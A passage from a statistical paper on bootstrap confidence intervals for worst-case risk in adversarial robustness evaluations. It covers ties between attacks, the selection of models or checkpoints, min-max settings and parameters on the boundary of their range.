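has to be the same for every shift $h$ that sampling error could produce. This criterion does not need $G$ to be Gaussian, but it can be awkward to check. What Fang and Santos add is that, for Gaussian errors, it holds only if the derivative is linear. An evaluator then needs to know only whether there is a tie.

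Several other papers describe the same obstacle. *General sample size analysis for probabilities of causation* (2026) attributes the failure to a jump in the derivative. If B leads C by any amount, the derivative is B's change, and if they are level, it is the larger of the two changes. When the true rates are level, the estimated rates are usually close but not equal, which gives the wrong derivative. Austern and Syrgkanis (2020), in *Asymptotics of the Empirical Bootstrap Method Beyond Asymptotic Normality*, show for a much wider class of statistics that the bootstrap behaves as if the population means had shifted by the sample's error. Hall and Miller (2010), in *Bootstrap confidence intervals and hypothesis tests for extrema of parameters*, study the largest of several estimated parameters directly and also report that standard bootstrap estimators are inconsistent for it.

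The invented data are unusually favorable because B and C break exactly 455 inputs each, so the redrawn errors have almost exactly the distribution they should have under a true tie. If the two attacks really are tied and overlap as much as they do here, their counts are equal in only about 6% of samples.

### One change chosen from a continuous range

The theory extends to an attacker who picks a rotation angle or a position for a sticker. The success rates then form a curve or surface over the allowed changes, and the estimand is its highest point. Cárcamo, Cuevas and Rodríguez (2019), in *Directional differentiability for supremum-type functionals*, prove that the supremum of any bounded function is directionally differentiable, without assuming that the function is continuous or that anything attains the supremum. If $r(\delta)$ is the risk from the change $\delta$ and $h(\delta)$ is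 a small disturbance of it, the derivative is

$$\phi'_r(h)=\lim_{\varepsilon\downarrow0}\ \sup\big\{h(\delta):\ r(\delta)\ge\sup r-\varepsilon\big\}.$$

The disturbance counts only at changes whose risk is within $\varepsilon$ of the maximum, as $\varepsilon$ shrinks to zero. When the range is closed and bounded and both functions are continuous, this reduces to the largest disturbance among the exact maximisers, just as for a finite list. The maximum is then fully differentiable, with respect to continuous disturbances, exactly when there is a single maximiser. So if the errors along the whole curve have a joint Gaussian limit, the naive bootstrap is consistent when one rotation is uniquely worst and inconsistent when two are equally bad.

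Symmetry can produce exact ties between attacks. Suppose a classifier gives every photograph and its mirror image the same label, and the two are equally common in the population. Rotating a photograph clockwise and then mirroring it gives the same picture as mirroring it first and then rotating it anticlockwise by the same angle. The risk at 25 degrees therefore equals the risk at −25 degrees, and unless the risk is highest with no rotation, two opposite rotations tie for the maximum.

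The requirement of a joint Gaussian limit is mild for a single angle, provided that no image flips between success and failure many times as the angle changes. It is more demanding for an image-sized pattern with thousands of freely adjustable pixels. A search over so many patterns may find one that breaks nearly all of the sampled images but far fewer new ones. The estimate itself is then poor, which matters more than how the bootstrap behaves at ties.

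The largest eigenvalue of a covariance matrix is also a maximum of averages over a continuous set, because it is the largest variance of the data along any direction. Dümbgen calls the eigenvalues a well-known counterexample to the bootstrap. *Tie-respecting bootstrap methods for estimating distributions of sets and functions of eigenvalues* (2009) reports simulations in which the conventional bootstrap works well when all the eigenvalues differ but has poorer coverage when some are equal.

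### How often the bounds are right

An inconsistent bootstrap can still give an interval with the right coverage. *Inference under random limit bootstrap measures* (2019) shows that inference can be valid even when the bootstrap distribution stays random in the limit, provided the bootstrap p-value is uniformly distributed between 0 and 1. For a confidence bound on the largest success rate, this p-value is the share of redrawn maxima at or below the true value. If that share is below 5% in exactly 5% of samples, the 95% lower bound has the right coverage.

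For tied attacks this share can be worked out. Take $K$ tied attacks with independent outcomes, as when the evaluator runs each on its own sample of inputs. Tied attacks that either succeed or fail have equal variances automatically. Measure everything in standard errors of a single rate and put the true rate at zero. In large samples the estimated rates are then independent standard normal variables $W_1,\dots,W_K$. A redraw adds fresh standard normal errors $V_1,\dots,V_K$, and the share of redrawn maxima at or below the truth is

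$$p=\Pr\Big(\max_k(W_k+V_k)\le0\ \Big|\ W_1,\dots,W_K\Big)=\prod_{k=1}^K\Phi(-W_k),$$

where $\Phi$ is the standard normal distribution function. Each factor is uniformly distributed between 0 and 1, so $p$ is a product of $K$ independent uniform variables. With one attack it is uniform, as it should be. With more attacks it piles up near zero.

The percentile lower bound is the 5th percentile of the redrawn maxima, so it lies at or below the truth when $p\ge0.05$. The upper bound lies at or above the truth when $p\le0.95$. Both coverages follow from the formula for a product of uniform variables:

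$$\Pr(p\ge c)=1-c\sum_{j=0}^{K-1}\frac{(-\ln c)^j}{j!}.$$

For two attacks and $c=0.05$, this is $1-0.05\times(1+3.00)=0.80$. The table gives the large-sample coverage of the percentile bounds and the two-sided interval, all at a nominal level of 95%.

| Tied, independent attacks | Lower bound | Upper bound | Two-sided interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 95% | 95% | 95% |
| 2 | 80% | 99.9% | 88% |
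| 3 | 58% | over 99.9% | 71% |
| 4 | 35% | over 99.9% | 50% |

With four tied attacks, the lower bound is too high in about two out of three samples. The two-sided interval contains the true value only half the time, and when it misses, it almost always lies above the true value.

The upper bound is conservative even when the attacks are not independent or exactly tied. Suppose B is the strongest attack. In every redraw, the largest rate is at least as large as B's rate, so the 95th percentile of the redrawn maxima is at least the 95th percentile of B's redrawn rates. That percentile is a valid upper bound on B's true rate, which is the strongest-attack risk. The evaluator does not need to know that B is the strongest. The argument fails only where the bootstrap fails for a single attack, for instance when even the strongest attack succeeds so rarely that the sample may contain no successes.

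A tie therefore makes the upper bound less precise but no less safe for someone certifying a model. The lower bound matters to people who need to show that the risk is high, such as a researcher claiming that the best of several attacks succeeds at least 40% of the time, or a regulator showing that a model exceeds a legal limit on risk. When attacks tie, the percentile bootstrap makes this bound too high, and the error grows with the number of equally good attacks.

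The basic bootstrap interval, which reflects the percentiles around the estimate, does much better here. The estimate tends to overshoot the truth, and the redrawn maxima tend to overshoot the estimate. A percentile interval adds the second overshoot to the first, whereas the basic interval subtracts it. For $K$ tied, independent attacks, the coverage of the basic interval's 95% lower bound lies between $0.95^K$ and 95%, so it is at least 90% for two attacks and 81% for four. The upper bound still covers at least 95% of the time. These results follow because whether the basic bounds cover depends on the share of redrawn maxima at or below $2W_{\max}$, where $W_{\max}$ is the largest of the estimates. That share lies between $\Phi(W_{\max})^K$ and $\Phi(W_{\max})$, and $\Phi(W_{\max})^K$ is uniformly distributed. The basic interval is still inconsistent, and intervals designed for ties come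 later.

Simulations agree with the direction of these results. *Improved small-sample inference for functions of parameters in the k-sample multinomial problem* (2024) studies the largest of several category probabilities, using 2,000 simulated data sets per setting. In small and moderate samples, the bootstrap interval contains the true value less often than it should. According to the paper, it is also likely to perform poorly under ties, even in large samples. Category counts are an unfavourable case because a trial that falls into one category cannot fall into another. When one estimated rate is too high, the others therefore tend to be too low, and the largest is even more likely to be largest by chance than if the rates were independent. For attacks on a shared set of inputs, the estimated rates usually tend to be too high or too low together.

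### Running the attacks on the same inputs

B and C have different outcomes on only 40 of the 1,000 inputs, so most of the luck in the sample affects both equally and has no influence on which of them comes out ahead. The effect on the estimate follows from an identity:

$$\max(\hat\theta_B,\hat\theta_C)=\frac{\hat\theta_B+\hat\theta_C}{2}+\frac{|\hat\theta_B-\hat\theta_C|}{2}.$$

The average of the two rates is unbiased, so if B and C are tied, the whole upward bias comes from the second term, which is half the absolute difference between the rates. If that difference is normal with mean zero and standard deviation $s$, its average absolute value is $s\sqrt{2/\pi}$. The bias is half of this, $s/\sqrt{2\pi}$, or about $0.40s$.

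For B and C, the difference on a single input is 1 with probability 0.02, −1 with probability 0.02, and 0 otherwise. Its variance is 0.04, so over 1,000 inputs $s=\sqrt{0.04/1000}=0.0063$ and the bias is 0.25 percentage points. If the evaluator had tested the two attacks on separate samples of 1,000 inputs, the variances would add up to $2\times0.455\times0.545=0.496$, giving $s=0.0223$ and a bias of 0.89 points. Running both attacks on the same inputs cuts the bias by more than two thirds and needs half as many inputs.

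The success rates of B and C have a correlation of 0.92 across samples, which also raises the coverage of the 95% percentile lower bound from 80% to about 92%. In the invented data, the two-sided percentile interval for strongest-attack risk runs from roughly 42.7% to 48.8%. The interval for B alone would be 42.4% to 48.6%, a difference too small to change most readers' decisions.

In the extreme case, two tied attacks break exactly the same inputs. Their estimated rates are then always equal, so the tie is harmless. Fang and Santos's theorem allows for this because it requires full differentiability only along directions in which sampling error can move. A results table with five variants of one jailbreak template may therefore be safer to bootstrap than a table with two unrelated attacks.

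The effect of choosing the strongest attack depends on how much the attacks' outcomes overlap, which published tables seldom report. *Where Can We Fool the Model's Mind?* reports four attacks on Gemini-3.5-Flash whose success rates lay within four points of each other. If all four were equally strong and their outcomes independent, the highest measured rate would exceed the true rate by about 3.9 points on average. If their outcomes overlapped heavily, the excess could be well under one point. Publishing the full table of outcomes, one row per trial, would let readers tell these cases apart.

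Subtracting a bootstrap estimate of the bias can leave most of the bias in place. The usual estimate is the average maximum across redraws minus the maximum in the original sample. For two tied attacks, this recovers on average only $\sqrt2-1$, or 41%, of the true bias, whatever their overlap, because the sample usually has a clear leader and a redraw is then less likely to change the order than a fresh sample would be. *Valuing Winners* (2026), a paper on choosing the best-performing arm of a randomised experiment, likewise finds that the standard bootstrap needs adjustment for both bias correction and inference when the arms have equal means.

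### Near-ties

Two different attacks rarely have exactly equal success rates. With any fixed gap between the two best attacks, the derivative is linear and the bootstrap is consistent. But this limiting result is of little use with a sample of 1,000, where a gap of half a point is hard to distinguish from none.

A more useful approximation lets the gap shrink as the sample grows, so that it stays comparable to the sampling error. If the true rates of two attacks lie $\lambda_1/\sqrt n$ and $\lambda_2/\sqrt n$ away from a common value, the scaled error of the maximum approaches

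$$\max(G_1+\lambda_1,\ G_2+\lambda_2)-\max(\lambda_1,\lambda_2).$$

Fang and Santos derive this limit and expect it to describe finite samples better than the limit for a fixed gap. Their limit changes smoothly from the tied case, where $\lambda_1=\lambda_2$, to the case of a clear leader, while the fixed-gap limit jumps from one to the other as soon as the gap is nonzero.

The same calculation as before gives the coverage of the percentile lower bound for two independent attacks. The gaps in percentage points assume success rates near 45.5%.

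| True gap in standard errors of one rate | Gap with 1,000 inputs | Gap with 100,000 inputs | Coverage of the 95% lower bound |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 0 | 80% |
| 0.5 | 0.8 | 0.08 | 87% |
| 1 | 1.6 | 0.16 | 91% |
| 2 | 3.1 | 0.31 | 94% |
| 3 | 4.7 | 0.47 | 95% |

When the true rates of two attacks differ by 0.16 points, the lower bound covers about 82% of the time with 1,000 inputs, almost as badly as for an exact tie. Coverage rises to 91% with 100,000 inputs and takes about a million to reach 95%. The bootstrap is consistent for this pair, as expected from the theory, but few evaluators will ever have enough inputs to benefit from that.

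No sample size is large enough for every pair, because at any $n$ some gaps are still too small. In statistical terms, the bootstrap is valid *pointwise*, at each fixed distribution without a tie, but not *uniformly* over all distributions. An evaluator who does not know the gap needs uniform validity, because with pointwise validity the sample size at which the interval becomes reliable depends on the gap.

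The derivative shows where uniformity is lost. A small example from Cárcamo and colleagues can be translated into an attack with one setting, $x$, that ranges from 0 to 1. Suppose first that the risk is the same at every setting. Adding a disturbance of $(1-x)/n$ then raises the largest risk by $1/n$, as the derivative predicts. Now suppose that the risk already had a slight slope, $x/n$, before the disturbance. The same disturbance exactly levels the slope and leaves the largest risk unchanged. The derivative at the level curve therefore gives the wrong answer for the sloping one, however large $n$ is and so however slight the slope.

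The bootstrap distribution can be close to the true one and still give an interval with poor coverage. *On the uniform asymptotic validity of subsampling and the bootstrap* (2012) shows this with a single success rate so close to 1 that a sample usually contains no failures. Suppose an attack succeeds on 99.99% of inputs. In a sample of 1,000, it has about a 90% chance of succeeding every time. The bootstrap interval then shrinks to the single point 100%, just as it shrinks to zero when no attack succeeds. Because the estimate's actual error is also tiny, the bootstrap distribution is nearly right by the usual measures of distance, yet the interval misses the true rate. A proof that the bootstrap distribution converges, even uniformly, therefore does not guarantee coverage.

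Better resampling methods are also limited. Fang and Santos propose a replacement that estimates the directional derivative separately and is consistent at ties. Austern and Syrgkanis prove that no method can estimate the distribution of the estimate's error consistently for every sequence of populations if that distribution changes when the means shift by too little to detect reliably. These results are compatible because the replacement is consistent at each fixed population, whereas the impossibility result concerns populations that change with the sample size, as near-ties do. The impossibility result also does not rule out safe intervals, since an interval can be wide enough for every possible gap without matching the true error distribution for any of them.

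The direction of the bootstrap's error in a single sample is unpredictable. In an example from Austern and Syrgkanis, the statistic is the larger of zero and an average whose true value is zero. The bootstrap's 95th percentile is too high in half of all samples and too low in the other half. The percentile upper bound is still cautious, because it also includes the sample's own error. But an evaluator who uses the redrawn values to estimate error in other ways, for instance to compute a standard error, cannot know whether the result is too high or too low.

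An evaluator can at least check whether the strongest attacks might be nearly tied, by counting how often each attack leads in the redraws. Leaving aside tied redraws, B and C would each lead in about half. Two tied attacks produce a split as lopsided as 97.5% to 2.5% in only about 5% of samples, so an attack that leads in a larger share than that probably is the stronger attack. D is 6.5 points behind and would practically never lead. A trails B by only 15 inputs. Because the four attacks together break only 480 inputs, A can succeed on at most 25 inputs where B fails. The standard deviation of the difference between A and B is therefore between 0.4 and 0.8 points, which puts A between 1.9 and 3.9 standard deviations behind. The exact figure depends on the overlap between A and B, which the evaluator can read from the full table of outcomes.

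## The smallest worst-case risk over several models

When an evaluator compares several models or settings on the test inputs and reports the lowest worst-case risk among them, that figure tends to be too low, because the lowest estimate is usually low partly by chance. Choosing the strongest attack has the opposite effect and makes a model look riskier than it is.

### Where the minimum comes from

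The most familiar case is a leaderboard such as RobustBench. The bootstrap works for each entry's score on its own. The kink appears only when a reader picks the top entry and ignores that it was selected for its score.

Tuning a defence on the test inputs has the same effect and is harder to spot. Rice, Wong and Kolter (2020), in *Overfitting in adversarially robust deep learning*, tracked models during adversarial training on CIFAR-10. The error rate on attacked test images fell to 43.2% shortly after the first cut in the learning rate, then rose to 51.4% by the end of training. A developer can therefore get a lower error by keeping an earlier checkpoint, a copy of the model saved partway through training. Rice and colleagues found that the headline result for TRADES, a well-known training method, relied heavily on picking the checkpoint with the lowest error on the test images. When they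 reran TRADES, that checkpoint had an error of 44.1%, compared with 50.6% for the final model. Although the 44.1% describes a single model, it is also the minimum over all the checkpoints.

Choosing the checkpoint on separate validation images means that the test risk is no longer a minimum over several models, because the test images are not used in the choice. According to *Better Diffusion Models Further Improve Adversarial Training* (2023), selecting checkpoints this way became the default after the work of Rice and colleagues.

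Sometimes the minimum itself is of interest. A developer who can adjust a filter's strictness may want to know whether any setting brings the risk below 10%, and a regulator may want to know the same before making 10% a legal limit. A fresh test of the selected setting does not answer this question, because another setting may have a lower risk.

### The best model and the selected model

Write $R(f)$ for the true worst-case risk of model $f$, $\hat R(f)$ for its estimate, and $\hat f$ for the model with the lowest estimate. The amount by which the reported figure understates the selected model's risk splits into two parts:

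$$R(\hat f)-\hat R(\hat f)=\Big[\min_f R(f)-\hat R(\hat f)\Big]+\Big[R(\hat f)-\min_f R(f)\Big].$$

*Valuing Winners* derives the same identity for a maximum and calls the last term regret. Regret is how much worse the chosen model is than the best one, so it is never negative.

Suppose two models have true risks of 45% and 46%, and an evaluator tests each on its own sample of 1,000 inputs, then recommends the one with the lower estimated risk. The evaluator picks the worse model about a third of the time. The lower estimate averages 44.5%, while the recommended model's true risk averages 45.3%. On average, the lower estimate therefore understates the best achievable risk by half a percentage point and the recommended model's risk by 0.8 points.

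An upper bound on the selected model's risk is also an upper bound on the true minimum, because the selected model cannot beat the best one, but an upper bound on the minimum may lie below the selected model's risk. A lower bound on the selected model's risk, however, may exceed the true minimum. *Non-asymptotic confidence bounds for the optimal value of a stochastic program* (2016) simulated a small minimax problem and computed a conventional lower bound on the optimal value from the losses of the solution that looked best in a sample of 128. The bound should have failed in about 10 of 100 runs, but it failed in 33 under one version of the problem and 36 under another. Regret probably contributed, since a bound fitted to the selected solution can easily lie above the optimum.

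The importance of the choice depends on how much the candidates differ. Rice and colleagues chose a checkpoint using 1,000 held-out training images, and its test error was 46.9%. The lowest test error of any checkpoint was 46.7%. On average, this gap is the sum of the regret from choosing on validation images and the amount by which the lowest test error falls below the true minimum. Neither part can be negative on average, so a gap of 0.2 points suggests that both were small. That is plausible for checkpoints from a single training run, because they misclassify mostly the same images.

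Separately developed models differ more. In *SOTA or Luck?*, Xu, Thomadsen and colleagues (2026) examined SWE-bench Verified, a set of 500 programming tasks on which 173 entries compete. The benchmark has no attacker, but the same arithmetic applies because the entry with the highest accuracy has the lowest error rate. Two entries shared the lead at 79.2%, and Xu and colleagues estimate that this score overstates the leaders' true accuracy by 0.9 points. During 2025 the top score rose 13 times, and 7 of those increases were smaller than 0.9 points. When they resampled the tasks, the two leaders kept first place with probabilities of 30.5% and 29.0%, and the third entry took it with probability 26.4%.

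### Tied models

For a finite list of models, the coverage calculation for tied attacks carries over with the signs reversed. Let $M$ models have the same true risk and independent outcomes, with $W_m$ the standardised error in model $m$'s estimate and $V_m$ the fresh error from a redraw, as before. The percentile bootstrap's 95% upper bound covers the truth when at least 5% of the redrawn minima lie at or above it, and their share is

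$$q=\Pr\Big(\min_m(W_m+V_m)\ge0\ \Big|\ W_1,\dots,W_M\Big)=\prod_{m=1}^M\Phi(W_m).$$

This is again a product of $M$ independent uniform variables, so the coverage formula from the previous section now applies unchanged to the upper bound. The last column of the table assumes 1,000 inputs per model and a true risk near 45.5%.

| Tied, independent models | Coverage of the 95% upper bound | Average shortfall of the lowest estimate |
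|---|---|---|
| 1 | 95% | 0 |
| 2 | 80% | 0.9 points |
| 3 | 58% | 1.3 points |
| 4 | 35% | 1.6 points |
| 10 | 0.1% | 2.4 points |

The lower bound is conservative for the same reason that the upper bound on the strongest attack was. But the upper bound is the one someone would cite as evidence of safety, and with four equally good models it is too low in about two of every three samples. With ten, it almost never covers the true value. Because choosing among tied models incurs no regret, these figures hold for the selected model's risk as well as for the true minimum.

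Evaluators normally test all models on the same inputs, which reduces the downward bias in the lowest estimate. Suppose the model in the invented data has a second version, the suite's true risk is 48% for both, and their outcomes differ on 10% of inputs. Their estimated rates then have a correlation of 0.80. The lower of the two estimates falls short of 48% by 0.4 points on average, and the upper bound covers the true risk about 90% of the time.

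Near-ties cause most of the same problems, and they are common in small benchmarks. On the planted-text benchmark of Zhang, Bertran and colleagues, the rough min-max figure was 13.8%, for Claude Sonnet 4.5, and GLM-5 was next at 16.7%. With about 90 cases, a single rate of 13.8% has a standard error of 3.6 points, which is larger than the 2.9-point gap between the two models.

That figure also contains a maximum over seven kinds of attack, which biases it upward. The two biases can nearly cancel. With two models, two attacks, four equal success rates and independent estimates of them, the estimate of the smallest worst-case risk exceeds the truth by only 0.10 standard errors on average. But an evaluator has no reason to expect the biases to cancel, since adding models pushes the estimate down and adding attacks pushes it up.

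Austern and Syrgkanis studied the bootstrap for this quantity, a minimum over one list of a maximum over another. They prove that it is consistent if the gap between any two model–attack pairs' success rates is much larger than $\log(p)/\sqrt n$ for lists of length $p$. With ten models, ten attacks and 10,000 inputs, every gap would have to be much larger than 2.3 percentage points, which is impossible for a hundred rates between 0 and 100%. The condition is stronger than necessary for short lists, where only ties that affect the optimum matter. Without this condition, they prove consistency only for a version of the bootstrap that shifts the redrawn data to have the true means, which an evaluator does not know.

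Their theorem for continuous ranges requires even more. The average loss must differ between any two combinations of setting and attack by at least a fixed multiple of the distance between them. Read literally, this condition is impossible for a continuous loss to meet when both the setting and the attack vary continuously, because some combinations must then have the same average loss. A setting that a developer can adjust continuously therefore needs a different approach.

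### A setting that varies continuously

Let $g$ be a setting in a closed and bounded range $G$, and let $r_k(g)$ be the probability that attack $k$ succeeds against the model at that setting. The value function turns the whole collection of risk curves into one number, the min-max risk:

$$V(r)=\min_{g\in G}\max_k r_k(g).$$

The estimate is $V(\hat r)$, computed from the sample's curves. Finding its error requires knowing how $V$ changes when a small disturbance $h_k(g)$ is added to each curve.

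Alexander Shapiro published an answer for a special case in 2008. It requires convex sets of settings and attacks, with a risk that is convex in the setting (it curves upwards) and concave in the attack. Writing $G^*$ for the optimal settings and $K^*(g)$ for the attacks that tie as strongest at $g$, the directional derivative is then

$$V'_r(h)=\min_{g\in G^*}\ \max_{k\in K^*(g)}h_k(g).$$

The formula keeps each optimal setting fixed, finds the largest disturbance among the tied attacks, and then takes the smallest of these values across the optimal settings. *Minimax asymptotics* (Meitz and Shapiro, 2025) shows that the formula is also valid whenever each optimal setting is a local minimum of each tied attack's risk curve. Otherwise it gives only an upper limit on the change, because the developer can respond to a disturbance by adjusting the setting.

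Their simplest example shows how much the developer's response matters. Let the setting $g$ range from −1 to 1, and let two attacks have losses $-g$ and $g$. The larger loss is $|g|$, so the optimum is $g=0$, where both losses are zero. Now add a small positive error $t$ to the first loss. If the developer stays at $g=0$, the worst loss rises to $t$. Moving to $g=t/2$ makes the two losses equal again, and the worst loss is only $t/2$.

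With an error $e_1$ in the first loss and $e_2$ in the second, the curves cross at $g=(e_1-e_2)/2$, and the new optimal value is

$$V=\frac{e_1+e_2}{2}.$$

This is linear in the errors. Reversing the signs of both errors reverses the sign of the effect, unlike at the tie between attacks B and C, where the larger error always determined the effect. So by the Fang–Santos theorem, the naive bootstrap is consistent here, as long as each redraw recomputes the optimal setting. Neither the min-max form nor a tie between attacks at the optimum is enough to make it inconsistent.

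That is fortunate, because optimisation often produces ties between attacks. For a fixed model, exactly equal success rates would usually be a coincidence, but a developer who keeps adjusting a parameter to weaken the strongest attack will often stop exactly where a second attack becomes equally strong.

### Lagrange multipliers and the limiting distribution

The weights of one half in the example are Lagrange multipliers. In general, Meitz and Shapiro attach a weight $\lambda_k$ to each attack that ties at the optimal setting $g^*$ and require

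$$\lambda_k\ge0,\qquad \sum_k\lambda_k=1,\qquad \sum_k\lambda_k\nabla r_k(g^*)=0,$$

where $\nabla r_k$ is the slope of attack $k$'s risk as the setting changes. One can read the weights as probabilities with which an attacker picks among the tied attacks. The last condition says that, against this random mixture, no small change of setting helps the developer. In the example the slopes are −1 and 1, so the only solution is one half each. With $d$ adjustable settings, at most $d+1$ attacks need positive weight.

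The multipliers determine the limit of the scaled error $\sqrt n\,(V(\hat r)-V(r))$. Write $\mathcal F_k(g)$ for the Gaussian limit of the scaled errors in the risk curves. Theorem 2.1 of Meitz and Shapiro covers losses that are convex in the setting for almost every input, with a convex range of settings. The limit is

$$\min_{g\in G^*}\ \max_{\lambda\in\Lambda^*}\ \sum_k\lambda_k\,\mathcal F_k(g),$$

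where $\Lambda^*$ is the set of all valid weights. Theorem 2.2 drops convexity but requires smooth losses, optimal settings in the interior of the range, and a single valid set of weights $\lambda(g)$ at each optimal setting. The maximum over weights then disappears, leaving

$$\min_{g\in G^*}\ \sum_k\lambda_k(g)\,\mathcal F_k(g).$$

Both theorems also assume that each input's loss is Lipschitz, meaning that when the setting or the attack changes, the loss changes by at most a constant times the size of that change. The constant may vary between inputs, but its mean square must be finite.

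These limits are generally not Gaussian. Corollary 2.1 gives the case in which they are. If the assumptions of Theorem 2.2 hold and there is only one optimal setting $g^*$, with one set of weights, the limit is normal with mean zero and variance

$$\sigma^2=\operatorname{Var}\Big[\sum_k\lambda_k\,\ell_k(X,g^*)\Big],$$

where $\ell_k(X,g)$ is the loss from attack $k$ on input $X$. Meitz and Shapiro do not discuss the bootstrap, but its consistency follows, since the derivative in this case is a fixed weighted average.

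A kink can return in two ways. If two quite different settings are equally good, the minimum over $G^*$ remains, and the situation resembles a finite list of tied models. The other possibility is that too many attacks tie. Add to the example a third loss, $g/2$, which is also zero at the optimum. Weights of one half on the first two losses still balance the slopes, but so do weights of one third on the first loss and two thirds on the third. The derivative becomes

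$$\max\Big(\frac{e_1+e_2}{2},\ \frac{e_1+2e_3}{3}\Big),$$

and the naive bootstrap fails. One dial brings two attacks level as a matter of course, but a third joins them only by accident. Meitz and Shapiro give a sufficient condition for avoiding this: the tied attacks are finite in number and their slopes are affinely independent, which for a single dial means at most two attacks with different slopes.

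Loh (2024), in *Inference under partial identification with minimax test statistics*, reaches a similar result for econometric tests that ask whether any parameter value fits a set of conditions. The only errors that count are those that a small movement of the parameter cannot absorb. A classical test of $L$ conditions with $k$ free parameters likewise has $L-k$ degrees of freedom, because fitting the parameters absorbs $k$ of them. In the two-loss example, moving $g$ absorbs the difference between the two errors and leaves their average. Loh's limit is exact under convexity or either of two other conditions, but in general it is only an upper bound.

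### Mixing two versions of a model

Randomising between models gives a practical case that meets all the assumptions of Corollary 2.1, even though each attack either succeeds or fails. Suppose a developer sends each request to version 1 of a model with probability $w$ and otherwise to version 2. An attacker commits to either method P or method Q and gets one try per request. Both methods succeed on both versions for 20% of inputs. For another 30%, only P on version 2 succeeds, and for another 30%, only Q on version 1 succeeds. Neither method succeeds on either version for the remaining 20%.

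P then breaks 20% of inputs on version 1 and 50% on version 2, while Q breaks 50% and 20%. The two risks are

$$r_P(w)=0.5-0.3w,\qquad r_Q(w)=0.2+0.3w.$$

The two risks cross at $w=0.5$, where both equal 35%. If the developer has to deploy one version for every request, the lowest worst-case risk is 50%, and the two versions tie. In large samples, the naive 95% upper bound covers that minimum only about 77% of the time. This is slightly worse than in the table because version 1's failures under Q and version 2's under P are negatively correlated. If the developer can mix the versions, the problem is smooth, even with the same two versions and test inputs. With 1,000 inputs, the min-max estimate has a standard error of 1.07 points, and the bootstrap interval is about 35% plus or minus 2.1 points.

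This interval is for the risk of the best mixture, but the evaluator does not know which mixture that is. At the estimated best mixture, the two measured risks are equal, so the gap between the two true risks equals the difference between their sampling errors. The larger true risk averages 35.5%. The 95% upper bound on the min-max risk covers the selected mixture's true worst-case risk only about 87% of the time.

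The evaluator can bound the selected mixture's worst-case risk by keeping $w$ fixed in every redraw. Let $c$ be the common measured risk at the selected mixture, and $e_P$ and $e_Q$ the errors in the two measurements. The mixture's true worst-case risk is $c+\max(-e_P,-e_Q)$, and the redrawn values are $c+\max(V_P,V_Q)$. Since Gaussian errors are symmetric, the two maxima have the same distribution in large samples, so the 95th percentile of the redraws covers the mixture's true risk 95% of the time. If the measured risk is exactly 35%, this bound is about 37.4%, compared with 36.8% for the min-max risk, which the evaluator can bound by re-optimising $w$ in each redraw.

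### Which assumptions neural networks meet

The theory suits a model with a few adjustable settings much better than a neural network with millions or billions of weights. Ordinary adversarial training also has a different form, because it maximizes the loss for each input before averaging. Meitz and Shapiro's form applies when the attacker must use one method or one perturbation for all inputs.

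Fixed-dimensional theory also assumes many more inputs than parameters. A network with enough weights could learn the correct answers to 1,000 test inputs and bring the measured risk close to zero without doing any better on new inputs. Recomputing the minimum in each of 10,000 redraws would mean training the network 10,000 times, with no guarantee that any run had found the true minimum. With a single adjustable parameter, one pass through its possible values is enough to find the minimum.

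A training loss is usually smooth in the weights if the network's activation functions are smooth, but a count of failures is not. As a developer raises a filter's threshold, each input switches abruptly between failure and success, which violates the Lipschitz assumption. The conclusion can still hold if each input switches at most once and the thresholds at which inputs switch are spread out smoothly. The errors in the risk curves then still have a joint Gaussian limit with continuous curves. Changing all the risks by at most some amount changes the min-max risk by no more than that amount, so the jumps in individual outcomes vanish from the limit.

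The problem is not convex in the network weights, which leaves Theorem 2.2, and that theorem requires unique multipliers. The optimal weights are not unique either, since swapping two hidden units along with their connections gives a different list of weights for the same network. Both lists produce the same outputs, and therefore the same errors, on every input, so taking the minimum over them changes nothing. But the problem of tied models would return if two optimal networks failed on different inputs.

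Of the requirements, a simple adjustable setting is most likely to violate the interior one. Many safety settings trade robustness against usefulness. A stricter filter, for example, may stop more attacks of every kind but refuse more harmless requests. In that case the risk keeps falling as strictness rises, no crossing of two risk curves produces a minimum inside the range, and the best setting is the strictest one the developer will allow.

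## When the best setting lies at the edge of its range

The strictest filter a developer will allow is a parameter on the boundary of its range. Most of what statisticians know about bootstrapping such parameters goes back to one small example, which Andrews introduced in *A Simple Counterexample to the Bootstrap* (1997) and published in *Inconsistency of the Bootstrap when a Parameter is on the Boundary* (2000).

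### A mean that cannot be negative

Take $n$ independent observations from a normal distribution with variance 1 and a mean $\theta$ that cannot be negative. The natural estimate is the sample mean, raised to zero if it comes out negative: $\hat\theta=\max(0,\bar X)$. Suppose the true mean is exactly zero. The scaled sample mean $Z=\sqrt n\,\bar X$ is then standard normal, and the scaled error of the estimate is

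$$\sqrt n\,(\hat\theta-\theta)=\max(0,Z).$$

Half of all samples give an estimate of exactly zero, and the rest give a positive one. The error is never negative and averages 0.40 standard errors.

If $Z^*$ is the fresh error in a bootstrap redraw, the redrawn estimate's scaled error is

$$\sqrt n\,(\hat\theta^*-\hat\theta)=\max(0,Z+Z^*)-\max(0,Z).$$

This distribution depends on $Z$. If the sample mean lies one standard error below zero, only 16% of redrawn estimates exceed the original estimate, whereas the original estimate exceeds the true value in half of all samples. If the sample mean lies two standard errors above zero, the redrawn errors are almost normally distributed, with nearly half negative. As with tied attacks, more data would not help.

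Lecture notes titled *Counterexamples to the Bootstrap* turn this into a proof using the law of the iterated logarithm, which implies that $Z$ repeatedly falls below any fixed negative level as the sample grows. Each time, the redrawn errors are too small. *Bootstrap Methods in Econometrics* (Horowitz, 2018) reaches the same conclusion from Enno Mammen's theorem that the bootstrap is consistent for a standardised average if and only if the average has a normal limit. Strictly, $\max(0,\bar X)$ is not an average, so the Fang–Santos theorem is a firmer basis. The directional derivative of $\max(0,x)$ at zero is $\max(0,h)$, which is not linear.

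### Percentile intervals at the edge

The percentile interval works here anyway. Raising negative values to zero never reverses the order of the redrawn means, so the percentiles of $\max(0,\bar X^*)$ are the percentiles of $\bar X^*$ with negative ones raised to zero. The 95% interval runs from $\max(0,\bar X-1.96/\sqrt n)$ to $\max(0,\bar X+1.96/\sqrt n)$. If the true mean is positive, this interval contains it exactly when the ordinary interval does, 95% of the time. If the true mean is zero, the upper end can never be too low, so coverage rises to 97.5%.

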